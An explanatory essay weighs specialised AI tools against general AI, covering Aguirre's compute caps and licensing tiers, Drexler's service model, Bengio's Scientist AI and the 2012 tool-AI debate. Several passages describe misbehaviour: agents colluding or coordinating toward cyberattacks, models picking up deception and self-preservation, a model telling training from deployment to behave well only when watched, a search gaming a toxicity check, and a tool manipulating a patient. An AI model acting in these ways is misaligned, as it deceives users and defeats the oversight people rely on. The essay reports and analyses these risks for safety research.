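# Specialised AI tools or general intelligence: which path is safer, and the case for slower progress

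## What the choice between specialised and general AI means

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) can build systems for a single job, such as predicting the shape of a protein, or systems meant to do nearly any mental work that people do. The largest AI companies now pursue the general kind, and researchers, company heads and governments disagree about whether that is wise and how fast the work should go. Demis Hassabis, chief executive of one of those companies, Google DeepMind, is among the doubters. He told The Guardian in 2025 that if he had had his way, AI would have stayed in the laboratory for longer and he would have "done more things like AlphaFold, maybe cured cancer or something like that". In 2026 the interviewer Cleo Abram read that quote back to him in *The Hardest Problem AI Ever Solved, with Google DeepMind CEO* and asked what the field had gained and lost since.

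AlphaFold, which won Hassabis a share of a Nobel Prize, is a specialised tool that predicts the shapes of proteins and can't do unrelated tasks such as drafting an email. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which partly determines what the protein does in the body. Biologists used to work out each shape by firing X-rays at the protein, which could take years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. AlphaFold predicts the shape from the sequence of amino acids, often in seconds. DeepMind ran it on the roughly 200 million proteins known to science and put the results in a free database.

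The setting changed in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that answers typed questions on almost any subject. Hassabis told Abram that Google and other laboratories had roughly equivalent systems, but their builders were so aware of the flaws that they did not foresee how many uses the public would find. Even OpenAI, he said, regarded the release as a research experiment. Google went to "code red", and Hassabis, who had sold DeepMind to Google on the promise that it could concentrate on science, ended up in charge of all of Google's AI, including consumer products. He calls the result a "ferocious commercial pressure race", with rivalry between the United States and China on top. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) describes the same shift from outside the companies, writing that in about five years AI went from a research field to an engineering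 and product field, and researchers stopped being in charge of it.

Hassabis sees some benefits in this. Progress is faster, the public can use systems only three to six months behind what the laboratories have, and people get used to the technology gradually. Millions of users also find faults that in-house testing misses. Still, he would have preferred a joint scientific effort modelled on CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, in which researchers understood each step before taking the next, even if that took a decade or two longer. Narrow systems like AlphaFold would have supplied medicines, materials and energy sources in the meantime.

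In this remark, Hassabis objects to the order and pace of events, not to general AI. DeepMind's pitch to investors in 2010, as McDowell (2026) reports it, was "Step one: Solve intelligence. Step two: Use it to solve everything else". Hassabis still works on both steps. According to The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis says Google DeepMind had to return to its startup roots*, he finishes one workday at DeepMind and begins another at around 10pm at Isomorphic Labs, its drug-discovery spin-off.

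### The terms

A *specialised tool*, or narrow AI, is built for one task or field and cannot act outside it. Hassabis gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov but could not have played noughts and crosses. Aguirre explains this limitation in terms of predictability. Everyone can predict that a top chess program will play chess, even though nobody can predict its every move (anyone who could would be able to beat it).

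*General-purpose AI* can perform a wide range of tasks across fields, including many that its makers never trained it for. Examples include the large language models behind ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. It is hard to predict both the range of these systems' behaviour and their particular answers. Some people call language models narrow because their training consists largely of predicting the next word. Aguirre seems right that this is misleading, because predicting text well takes so many different abilities that the training produces a general system anyway.

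Specialised systems can still be built with general methods. DeepMind's AlphaZero started with only the rules of a game, played 100,000 games against itself, trained a new version on the results and repeated the cycle. After about 17 rounds it had progressed from random moves to playing better than the world champion, and the same procedure worked for both Go and chess. Hassabis expected his narrow systems to draw in this way on general algorithms that researchers were developing for more ambitious purposes. A world that built only specialised tools could therefore still learn much of what it would need to build general ones.

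*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) usually means AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive work, but definitions vary widely. Aguirre reserves "full" AGI for a system that can learn new skills and perform essentially every cognitive task at least as well as top experts, which no human can do. He also mentions leaked documents in which OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly tied the term to AI that earns OpenAI $100 billion. He thinks "human level" is no clearer, because people differ enormously from one another and AI is already far better than them at some tasks and worse at others. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions* reports that Hassabis sees a "very good chance" of AGI within five years, but this forecast depends heavily on how he defines AGI. *Superintelligence* means AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive work.

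An *agent* is a system that pursues goals over many steps and acts without approval of each step. It doesn't need broad abilities or high intelligence, so a simple program that bids in online auctions is an agent. Capable general agents took longer to arrive than chatbots, and Aguirre's arithmetic helps explain why. If a task takes 20 steps and every step has to be correct, a system needs about 97% reliability on each step to finish the task correctly half the time.

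### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre puts these distinctions into a diagram of three overlapping regions: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope and adaptability), and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). He thinks systems that are high in all three would be the most powerful and the most dangerous, and he reads AGI as "autonomous general intelligence" to make the point. He wants governments to stop developers from building such systems.

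He calls any system outside the centre Tool AI, provided that people can control it. A general system can also qualify if it lacks autonomy or superhuman ability. In a later chapter, *Engineering the future*, he gives examples that are strong on only one property: the auction bidder for autonomy, a small language model for generality, and AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, for intelligence. Systems that combine two properties are more useful and riskier. He does not claim that tools are harmless, and compares a chainsaw with a pet tiger.

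Four familiar systems fall roughly as follows.

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Very low: it returns a prediction and stops | Very low: one scientific task | Very high at that task |
| Driverless car | High while on the road | Low: driving only | High enough to drive in traffic |
| Chatbot | Low: it waits for a question | High | High in many fields, with uneven results |
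| Coding agent of 2026 | High within a task that a person has set | High: it runs on a general language model | High, above all in programming |

A driverless car is a specialised tool, because it can only drive, but it is also an agent, because it makes thousands of decisions without human approval. Its mistakes can kill. Specialisation limits the kinds of harm a system can do, but it does not determine whether a person checks each action.

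Chatbots have the opposite profile. In an interview summarised in TWiT's *Beyond Tool AI*, Aguirre said that systems at the time mostly "sit there until you ask them to do something". A coding agent, by contrast, can read through a company's files, write a program, run it, find the errors and try again without anyone approving each step. Aguirre's March 2025 essay listed advanced coding assistants as examples of Tool AI. A year later, Hassabis told Abram that the field was entering an "agentic era" of systems that can complete whole tasks on their own. Of the four systems in the table, the coding agent is closest to the centre.

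A chatbot and a coding agent may run on the same trained model. They differ in the software around the model, which in an agent gives the model tools, feeds the results back to it and lets it continue. Aguirre notes that developers can turn language models into agents with such software, and that his categories are points on a continuum. A company can therefore move a system towards the centre of the diagram without training anything new, which makes the boundary harder to enforce than it looks in the diagram.

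### Direction and pace

Hassabis's wish combines a view on direction (what kind of AI to build) with a view on pace (how fast to build it). A view on one doesn't settle the other, though people often argue as though it did.

His own ideal was general and slow, with AGI still the goal but ten or twenty years further off. The race he describes is general and fast. Aguirre comes close to specialised and fast, though his tools include general systems of limited power. He opposes building AGI, but he proposes an Apollo-scale US government effort to build controllable AI and a national investment in AI for science, and he expects Tool AI to remain an enormous industry. A health ministry that licensed only single-purpose diagnostic programs, each after years of trials, would be following a specialised and slow policy. It could cite Aguirre's warning in *Engineering the future* that even tools bring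 serious risks if they arrive suddenly and society has little time to adapt.

The questions of direction and pace affect each other. A legal cap on compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI, would slow the largest general systems and leave most specialised ones alone, so it would affect both direction and pace. Aguirre allows that humanity may one day choose to build more powerful systems, once it has the science and the institutions to do so safely. A company planning its next product would treat this "not yet" as guidance on what kind of AI to build, while someone thinking about the next century would treat it as guidance on how fast to proceed.

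The case for specialised AI and the case for slower progress still need separate support. Even if protein predictors are safer than coding agents, that is no reason to build them slowly. Similarly, a finding that society needs ten more years to prepare for AGI would not show that AGI is the wrong goal.

### Development and diffusion

"Slower AI" can also mean a slower pace of development, which is how fast the most capable systems improve, or a slower pace of diffusion, which is how fast firms, institutions and households adopt existing technology.

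AlphaFold shows how long the gap between a tool's release and its practical effects can be. DeepMind has already predicted the structures of nearly all known proteins, and scientists can look them up for free. But Hassabis told Abram that a drug takes about ten years to develop on average and that only about 10% of candidates get through all the clinical stages. In 2026 he cited some drugs in trials that AlphaFold had helped develop, and he hoped to see dozens within a few years. Chatbots now go from the laboratory to the public within months, but reorganising the work of a hospital or court around one is a much bigger step than giving people access to it.

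If every company stopped training new models tomorrow, diffusion would continue because employers would go on finding uses for the current ones. Keep the Future Human says users have "only scratched the surface" of those. A rule against AI in medical diagnosis would slow diffusion in that field but not the development of new models. Whether it helps to slow development or diffusion depends on the harm. Job losses come mainly from diffusion, because an employer has to adopt a system before it displaces anyone. A system that escapes its developers' control could do damage before any customer has used it, and slower adoption would not prevent that.

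### State risk and step risk

Whether slowing development reduces danger depends on how the danger arises. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes between two kinds of risk. *State risk* grows with the time spent in a given condition, just as a family is more likely to experience a flood the longer it lives beside a river. *Step risk* comes from making a particular transition, however long it takes. Bostrom's example is that crossing a minefield twice as fast does not halve the danger.

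To use invented numbers, suppose that a gain in AI capability takes five years. During that time rival companies are racing and anyone can download fairly powerful models, which creates a 1% chance of catastrophe each year. Suppose also that the more capable system at the end has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe when it arrives. The state risk is then 4.9% over five years. If the same gain takes ten years, the state risk rises to 9.6% and the step risk stays at 10%. Delay on its own therefore raises the total chance of catastrophe from 14.4% to 18.6%.

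The case for delay therefore depends on what people do with the time. In this example, five extra years of safety research would have to cut the step risk from 10% to about 5.4% to break even, and any further reduction would be a gain. Waiting also helps only up to a point. If the same gain took twenty years, the state risk alone would reach 18.2%, and the slow path would be more dangerous than the five-year path even if researchers eliminated the step risk.

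These results depend heavily on the annual state risk. If it were 0.1% instead of 1%, the twenty-year path would break even once the step risk fell from 10% to 8.6%, a much easier target. The annual risk could also change with the pace. Hassabis's CERN-like project would have taken longer, but it would also have replaced a commercial race with a joint effort, which might be safer to live under. If cooperation halved the annual risk from 1% to 0.5%, ten years of it would carry the same 4.9% state risk as five years of racing.

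## The case for specialised tools

Most people who prefer specialised tools to AGI expect and want AI to keep improving. They object only to building a system that can do almost any job, works out for itself how to do it, and acts without asking. Three proposals describe what to build instead. Aguirre would let developers build almost anything that lacks at least one of autonomy, generality and superhuman intelligence. The engineer Eric Drexler would spread general ability over many separate services, so that no single system had all of it. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a pioneer of modern neural networks, wants a system with very broad knowledge and no goals. All three are mainly concerned about danger, whereas Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field, favours specialisation because he expects it to work better.

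### Aguirre and Tegmark: leave one property out

Aguirre thinks that people are so effective because they combine autonomy, generality and intelligence, and that a machine with all three could replace a worker entirely. He believes companies are racing to build one because whoever automates human labour can hope for a large share of the world's $100 trillion yearly output.

Aguirre's argument about control starts with speed. If a chief executive's employees all worked a hundred times faster than she did, they would each do a hundred days' work in the day she took to respond to a report. A superintelligent system would also do things its owner could not understand, and Aguirre compares that owner to a fern in charge of General Motors. He supports the comparison with Ashby's law of requisite variety, a principle from control theory which says, roughly, that a controller must have as many settings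 as the controlled system has ways to vary. He admits that the formal results in this area are less thorough than those of pure mathematics.

The fern comparison is weak in one respect. General Motors has purposes of its own, but a company that sincerely wanted to please its slow chief executive might serve her quite well. Aguirre answers that making a system care about what people want is far harder than making it behave as though it cares. He adds that obedient systems would also be dangerous, because they could give enormous power to a few companies or governments, and rival states might fight to stop one another from building them first. He has since announced another essay, *Control Inversion*, on the Keep the Future Human website. It argues that superintelligent agents would absorb power rather than grant it to their makers.

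Keep the Future Human would also let developers combine several tools into one system, provided that people can follow what passes between them. The combined system might be very capable even if no part of it came close to AGI. Aguirre wants a guarantee for any system that acts on its own, meaning a stated probability of failure and a reason to believe it. Engineers already publish such figures in other safety-critical fields. He accepts that this approach would delay some cures, and considers that a real drawback.

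Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who co-founded the Future of Life Institute with Aguirre and others, puts more weight on guarantees. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), he and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro propose that AI should produce software together with a mathematical proof that the software obeys stated rules. Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but a short, simple program can check one, so nobody would need to trust the AI that found it. Tegmark also often compares AI with medicines, which companies can't sell until they have satisfied independent experts. He expects useful tools to pass a similar test and uncontrollable AGI to fail it.

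Aguirre endorses the idea of proofs, but notes that they currently work only for quite short programs and simple properties, such as whether a person can shut the program down. A proof also covers only what someone has written down exactly. "The program never sends data outside this network" may be exact enough, but "the drug is safe" is not.

### How Aguirre would enforce the limit

Nobody can measure generality or autonomy precisely, so Aguirre bases his outer barrier on compute, which regulators can count. The chip supply chain is also narrow. One company, ASML, makes the machines that etch advanced AI chips. TSMC manufactures most of the chips, and a handful of firms such as Nvidia design them.

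He proposes two caps. The first limits the training of any system to 10^27 floating-point operations (FLOP, meaning single additions or multiplications), about fifty times his figure for GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in 2023. The second limits a running system to 10^20 FLOP per second.

The speed cap addresses the worry about the slow chief executive better for some systems than for others. Aguirre estimates that o3, an OpenAI model that works through long chains of reasoning, used 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP on a single puzzle that people solve in 10 to 100 seconds. It would need around 10^20 FLOP per second to match human speed, so the cap would limit it to roughly that speed. But GPT-4 needed only about 3 × 10^15 FLOP per second to match human speed, so the same cap would let a system of that type run about 30,000 times faster than a person.

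Some of the enforcement could be built into the chips. A chip can prove roughly where it is by answering a signed message, because no signal travels faster than light, so a quick enough reply means the chip is nearby. Manufacturers could also build chips that need a new licence for each block of computation, so a regulator could switch off a model by withholding the licence. In Aguirre's example timetable, the US government would first ask companies to stop any training run above the cap. Within about a year, it would require them to register runs above 10^25 FLOP. The United States, China and the other countries that make advanced chips would then set up an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, with power to raise or lower the caps.

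Compute limits would probably have to be lowered often. Aguirre cites a study in which the compute needed for a given performance at image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If general systems improved at that rate, developers could do with 10^27 FLOP after five years what would have taken about 10^29 at the start. He concedes that a fixed limit would then not be useful for very long.

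Below the caps, Aguirre relies on liability and licensing. A developer whose system combined all three properties would face strict liability, meaning it would have to pay for harm even if nobody could show it was at fault. Courts already apply this rule to explosives and wild animals. Liability would also be joint and several, so an injured person could pursue any company responsible for the system. Executives would be personally liable for gross negligence. A developer could return to ordinary, fault-based liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow or passive, which would be easier if the system lacked two of the properties. Aguirre hopes these terms would lead most companies not to build AGI until they could make it safe.

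His licensing tiers follow the same count.

| Tier | System | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three properties | No requirement | No requirement |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | No requirement | Depends on risk and use; may need an approved safety case |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | Approved safety case and independent audits |
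| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Official approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case that guarantees a limit on the risk, plus controls such as a permanent kill switch |
| RT-4 | Above either compute cap | Banned unless countries agree to lift the cap | Banned unless countries agree to lift the cap |

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. The essay places both GPT-4 and AlphaFold in RT-1, GPT-4 because it is general but below expert level, and AlphaFold because it is expert at only one thing. Aguirre would make an exception for an expert virology system, moving it up a tier even if it were narrow and passive, because a malicious user could do so much harm with it.

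The definition of autonomy matters most in practice. A system counts as strongly autonomous if it can carry out long tasks without much supervision, or if someone could easily make it do so. The second condition would cover many chatbots, because developers have become good at turning them into agents. A leading coding agent of 2026 would plausibly qualify as RT-3. Aguirre grants that pushing one property very hard tends to raise the others, so the empty space around the centre of his diagram may be smaller than it looks.

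### Drexler: many services and no single agent

Aguirre points to Drexler's book-length report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), for the idea of composite systems. Drexler argued that people who feared superintelligence were picturing a single mind with purposes of its own, while AI in practice was a set of products that did jobs. He called the end point of AI's development Comprehensive AI Services, and argued towards it in several steps.

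He begins with a single service, such as translation. The system takes in a text and returns it in another language, using a limited amount of time and computing power. It may translate better than any human, but the job doesn't require it to have goals for what happens next, let alone a plan for the coming year.

Drexler then treats AI research as a collection of such jobs. Researchers gather data, propose network designs, train and test the networks, and look for errors. Companies can automate these jobs one at a time, and each improvement helps with the rest. For example, better programming services speed up the search for better network designs, which lead to better programming services. People usually associate this accelerating loop with an AGI rewriting itself. In Drexler's version no system rewrites itself, because the services that make the improvements are separate from the products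 they improve.

Once enough AI development is automated, AI services can build new AI services. Suppose a hospital wants a program that recognises a rare disease in scans. It sends a request, and the development services collect data, train and test a model, and deliver a narrow product. If this becomes quick and cheap, then for almost any task anyone can specify, a service either exists or soon will. The collection of services is then as general as AGI. A human doctor learns and practises medicine with the same brain, but Drexler argues that machines can separate the two.

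Services can also coordinate large projects. One might divide a project into parts while others compare rival plans or look for flaws. Some services may be agents, each with an assignment, a budget and an end date, but the design includes no agent whose goals cover everything. People decide which services to develop and which results to use. Drexler thinks this need not slow research much, because people can review the purposes and effects of products and leave the routine technical steps to machines.

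The services might still collude against their users, so Drexler proposes making them unlike one another. If several systems have different training, share little information and earn rewards for finding one another's mistakes, one honest report is enough to ruin a conspiracy. But Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) warn in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that even narrow AIs could collude. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), Bengio described incidents from the preceding months in which agents coordinated towards goals that nobody had specified, such as launching cyberattacks.

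Drexler meant his model partly as a forecast, and its record so far is mixed. Automated AI research looks much more plausible now than it did in 2019. But the industry trained a few very large general models and used them for all kinds of work, instead of training thousands of separate specialists. A company that wanted a planner, a programmer and a critic today would probably give different instructions to three copies of one model. Those copies would share their training and perhaps their blind spots, so the company would have to pay extra for the variety that Drexler counts on.

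### Bengio: broad knowledge without goals

Bengio's Scientist AI is a general system that should be able to estimate the probability of any statement someone can put into words, whether about a protein, an election or the plans of another AI. Unlike AlphaFold, which is limited to a narrow subject, Scientist AI is a specialised tool only in the sense that it explains and predicts without acting as an agent.

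Bengio and colleagues divide agency into three "pillars", borrowing from the AI researcher David Krueger and from Tegmark. *Intelligence* is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it. *Affordances* are the actions open to a system; a person with locked-in syndrome may be very intelligent and still have none. *Goal-directedness* means preferring some outcomes to others. They argue that a system needs all three to escape human control, so removing any one would prevent most such disasters. Their design keeps intelligence, removes goals and limits affordances to reporting probabilities. They restrict two pillars so that if one restriction fails, the other still applies.

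"Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks: Can Scientist AI Offer a Safer Path?" argues that current training gives models agency that nobody asked for. Language models first learn to imitate human writing, and can pick up deception and self-preservation from it. Developers then reward the models for answers that people approve of, which favours flattery and can favour deception. Scientist AI, the paper's proposed alternative, would explain what people write and do without copying it.

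The system has two parts. A *world model* proposes theories that could explain the data, and an *inference machine* answers questions by combining those theories. Each theory gets a weight by Bayes' rule:

P(theory | data) ∝ P(data | theory) × P(theory)

The first factor on the right measures how well the theory accounts for the data. The second is larger for simpler theories, and falls exponentially with the number of bits it takes to write the theory down. If two theories fit equally well and one is ten bits longer, the longer one gets about a thousandth of the weight of the shorter one.

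The inference machine answers a question by averaging the predictions of all the theories, weighted by how likely each theory is. Suppose a theory with 70% of the weight gives a new compound a 1% chance of causing liver damage, and a rival theory with the other 30% gives it a 50% chance. The weighted average is 15.7%. A conventionally trained network might use only the likelier theory and output 1%. In practice there are far too many theories to list, so a second neural network has to learn to approximate the average.

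A system that learns from human text also has to separate what is true from what people say. LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio set up to build Scientist AI, has developed a method for this since the first paper. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) call it *contextualisation* in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. If a website states that a certain vitamin prevents cancer, the training data records only that this author made this claim on this date. "The vitamin prevents cancer" becomes a separate, unobserved statement, and the system has to give it a probability. The author may have made the claim because it is true, or because they wanted to sell vitamins.

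The other main part of the design is *consequence-invariant* training. The training process scores a prediction against a fixed set of data and never rewards it for what happened after someone used it. A system rewarded for accurate election forecasts might learn to issue forecasts that cause the results they predict. LawZero could still add an election's results to the data for a later version, but only as facts to explain. The 2025 paper also suggests, as a precaution, asking for predictions about an imagined world where the forecast has no influence.

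When a task requires action, the agency comes from outside the predictor. *AI Safety (2026)* describes ordinary software, called a scaffold, that receives a goal and proposes actions. Before the scaffold carries out each important action, the predictor estimates its benefits and harms, and the system refuses if the estimated harm exceeds a threshold. The same check could screen the actions of agents that other companies build, which may turn out to be its main use.

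In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues try to put an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor by accident. They sort all possible predictors into bands by how well they score on the training objective. If R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and C is the greatest factor by which training could multiply that share, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor is at most C × R. For example, with invented numbers, if at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in any band and training multiplies that share by at most a thousand, the limit is one in a million.

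The argument depends on C and R being small, and nobody has measured either for a real system. The argument for a small R is that a serious catastrophe would take many mutually consistent false reassurances, which very few predictors would produce by chance. C should be small because training never rewards consequences, so nothing in it directly favours the dangerous few. The paper does not cover deliberate misuse, disasters that follow from honest mistakes, or the safety of agents built on top of the predictor. It also judges harm by what the system could reasonably infer from its data, so even a perfectly honest guardrail will miss a hazard if the data contain no hint of it.

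### What LawZero has done so far

Bengio launched LawZero on 3 June 2025, as Booth (2025) reported in *Most-Cited Computer Expert Wants to Make AI More Trustworthy*. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, philanthropic backers gave it $40 million. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that the two governments have since backed it with C$300 million, and that there are plans for a Berlin office and dedicated computing facilities in Canada. TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec* puts the Canadian share at C$150 million and the German share at €100 million.

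The scientific output is still mostly argument and design. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents the July safety case as a foundation that rests on assumptions, and proposes experiments to test them. The safety case lists what contextualisation has to achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it. LawZero has also run experiments on existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it read a particular sentence, then asked it which sentence they had disturbed. The models could easily tell, often with perfect accuracy. Given examples, the models could also learn to distinguish a disturbance that developers use in training from one that developers sometimes add when a model is in service. This matters for safety because a model that can tell when it is in training could behave well only then,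 but the result does not show that a Scientist AI would work.

The obvious difficulties are time and money. Bengio and colleagues require a guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent it guards, since a cleverer agent could find a way around it. LawZero therefore has to keep up with companies that together spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year. In the 2025 paper, the team admitted that the inference methods it hoped to use had worked only on theories within single fields, with networks much smaller than those at the frontier. Its short-term plan is to adapt an existing frontier model into a guardrail. This could be done much sooner, but the adapted model would keep some of the imitative habits that Scientist AI is supposed to avoid.

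Bengio told Fortune (2026) that even a safe method could be misused "in the wrong hands for political reasons", and LawZero has recruited a prominent board to help with decisions about such risks. In CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, he says he wants companies and governments to stop developing ever more capable systems. Yet his team also foresees using Scientist AI to help people build superintelligence more safely. Aguirre would not allow superintelligence to be built until humanity as a whole had decided to build it.

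### Looking for a drug under each design

Suppose a research team wants a molecule that blocks a protein on which a certain cancer depends, without poisoning the liver.

Under Aguirre's rules, the team would work with separate tools. One program predicts the protein's shape, another suggests molecules that might fit it, and a third estimates their toxicity. A chatbot of about human ability summarises the literature. The chemists read the results and choose which few of the thousands of candidates to make. They might add an autonomous but narrow robot that mixes and tests compounds overnight. They could not hand the whole programme to one highly capable system with instructions to cure the cancer. Keeping the chemists in charge would limit the work to the speed of their decisions.

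With Drexler's services, the team would describe the drug it wants and a planning service would divide up the search. If no existing program predicted liver damage well for this family of molecules, a development service would train a new one, test it on compounds with known effects and add it to the project. Other services would look for reasons to reject the leading candidates. The team would receive a shortlist with a record of the tests behind it. To the team, the services might look like a single drug company. Problems are most likely to arise where the services interact, because each can do its own job well and the result can still be bad. For example, if the search service learns which molecules the toxicity service tends to approve, it may find ones that pass the test but still damage the liver.

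Bengio and colleagues propose that researchers ask a Scientist AI questions, such as how likely it is that blocking a particular protein slows a tumour. The AI would treat each published study as a claim to explain, and allow for the possibility that the result was a fluke. If two theories survived, it could work out which experiment would best distinguish between them. Bengio and colleagues argue that probabilities are enough to design experiments, so research does not need an AI that pursues goals. To run the experiment, the researchers could use a narrow agent that controls only the laboratory robot; Bengio and colleagues give a drug-discovery machine as an example. Before each step, the Scientist AI would estimate the chance of harm, and the laboratory's software would block any step whose estimated risk was above a set limit.

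### What the designs share

All three proposals draw on the same few safety mechanisms, in different proportions, and each mechanism depends on an assumption that could fail.

*Bounded scope* means that a system can affect only a limited part of the world. The laboratory robot can ruin an experiment but can't empty a bank account. This limit protects people only if the boundary holds and the worst harm lies outside it. A program that designs medicines can also design poisons, so a narrow scope is much better at keeping a system from acting outside its task than at preventing misuse. Bounded scope adds the least protection for Scientist AI, which can cover any subject and is restricted only in the form of its output.

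Narrow tasks also tend to have testable outputs. Biologists can compare thousands of predicted protein shapes with measured ones before they rely on the program. Relying on such tests assumes that they resemble the real use and that the right answer arrives in time to matter. The assumption holds very well for protein shapes and less well for the toxicity of an unfamiliar family of molecules. It hardly holds at all for the question a guardrail would most need to get right, which is whether an action will lead to a catastrophe years from now. Testing is of little help there, so LawZero has to rely heavily on theoretical work.

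A system with no long-run goals has no use for money, allies or its own survival once the current task is over. This helps only if training does not create unintended goals and nobody supplies goals later. Consequence-invariant training addresses the first condition. The second is harder to meet, because a user could repeatedly ask a Scientist AI what an agent would do next and carry out every answer, making the tool part of an agent.

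The last mechanism is a *human decision* between output and action, which depends on a person who understands the output, has time to consider it and is free to refuse. A chemist who reviews a thousand candidate molecules in an eight-hour day has under thirty seconds for each. Aguirre would address this by limiting how fast and how capable the systems can be. Drexler and Bengio would give most of the reviewing to other software. People would then decide what that software should look for and what chance of harm the laboratory will accept.

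## The case for general systems

Since at least 2012, critics have attacked the idea of keeping a person between an AI's output and any action. They first argued that agents would outperform passive tools. The argument that broad systems would outperform narrow ones became prominent later, with large language models. People often conflate the two, but an argument for agents does not necessarily support broad systems.

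### The tool AI exchange

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, started the exchange while deciding whether to recommend the Singularity Institute to donors. The institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) worked on giving a future AGI goals that would suit people. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Karnofsky criticised the institute for assuming that an AGI would be an agent.

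Karnofsky's model for a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the driver free to ignore it. He said that agents and tools both begin by calculating which action would score highest on some measure, given a fixed set of data. An agent then carries out the action, whereas a tool shows it to the user along with its likely results and the alternatives. If programmers can separate calculating an action from carrying it out, they can build the tool. The tool has no instructions to get the user to agree, so Karnofsky saw no reason to expect it to trick anyone.

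Karnofsky's tool was still an AGI because it could plan anything for anyone. That makes it a forerunner of Bengio's Scientist AI rather than of AlphaFold.

Karnofsky answered some objections in advance, in a passage that forum users reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*. He argued that a tool could help improve its own software for a set number of rounds and then stop. If it needed more data, it could recommend that people collect some. Someone might still build an agent to gain power over rivals, but he thought a programmer that reckless would be unlikely to apply the institute's theories, so the world would need security measures against such people.

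Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, replied in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) that the calculation was the hard part. Even Google Maps can't check every route, so it takes shortcuts, and on harder problems the shortcuts largely determine the answer. His example was the Rubik's Cube, for which researchers needed 15 years to prove that some position takes at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that could solve any position within 20. A planner that outdid people at such problems would have to do original computer science and write its own code. Its builders would need to understand that process about as well as if they were building an agent.

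Yudkowsky also worried about the second step. Suppose the tool proposes a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure a cancer. The chemists can't follow the reasons, so the programmers add a requirement that users end up with accurate beliefs about the plan. The program now chooses its words for their effect on a person. Yudkowsky adapted a commenter's example in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program tells him that he will certainly die soon, and he kills himself, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

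Yudkowsky also denied that software naturally develops as a source of advice. Cars adjust their fuel mix and computers reallocate memory without user input, but people notice the small part of software that requests it.

The AI researcher Katja Grace suggested a partial fix in *Superintelligence 16* (2014). Designers could have the tool search for a plan that would work if followed, instead of a message that would get someone to act. A plan that sounded terrible would then score as well as an attractive one, so the search would not favour disguise. The user could still overlook a disastrous side effect. Bengio's rule that training must never reward a prediction for its consequences is a much more developed version of this idea, and I think it answers the suicide example better than anything Karnofsky wrote at the time.

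In chapter 10 of *Superintelligence*, which Grace summarised for a reading group in *Superintelligence 15* (2014), Bostrom distinguished three types of AI. Oracles only answer questions, genies carry out a command and wait for the next, and sovereigns pursue long-range aims on their own. An oracle is the easiest to confine, but it could give its owner enormous power, and anyone who could build one that understood any question could probably also build a generally capable AI. Bostrom added that each type could more or less imitate the others, so they differ in how people might control them rather than in what they could ultimately do.

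In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom treated tools, which have no goals by design, as a further type of system, and he worried about the search inside them. In one experiment he describes, researchers used an evolutionary program to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, without the usual components. The program produced a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. A strong enough search for a way to achieve a harmless goal might likewise find a plan that no designer would have considered or wanted. Bostrom therefore suggested that an explicit agent could be more predictable than a supposed tool, because its designers would at least have written down what it was for. The worry grows with the range of solutions a search can consider, so it is serious for a universal oracle but slight for AlphaFold, which can only return the positions of atoms.

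### Why agents tend to win

The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen moved the debate from safety to competition by arguing, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, that agents would outcompete tools in the market and surpass them in intelligence.

The market argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how far one slow step limits a whole process. If people account for a share *h* of the time a job takes, and software does the rest *s* times faster than before, then

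overall speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

Suppose software takes nine hours to prepare a decision and a manager takes one hour to approve it. Making the software ten times faster cuts the total from 10 hours to 1.9. Making it instant cuts the total to one hour, all of it spent on the manager's approval. The better the AI gets, the more a company gains by removing the person, even if the AI is somewhat worse than the person at judging the result.

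People who use AI tools may also come to contribute little. Gwern gives the example of "advanced chess", in which human players use chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later players let the programs choose most of the moves, and by about 2007 human mistakes, including slips of the mouse, decided many games.

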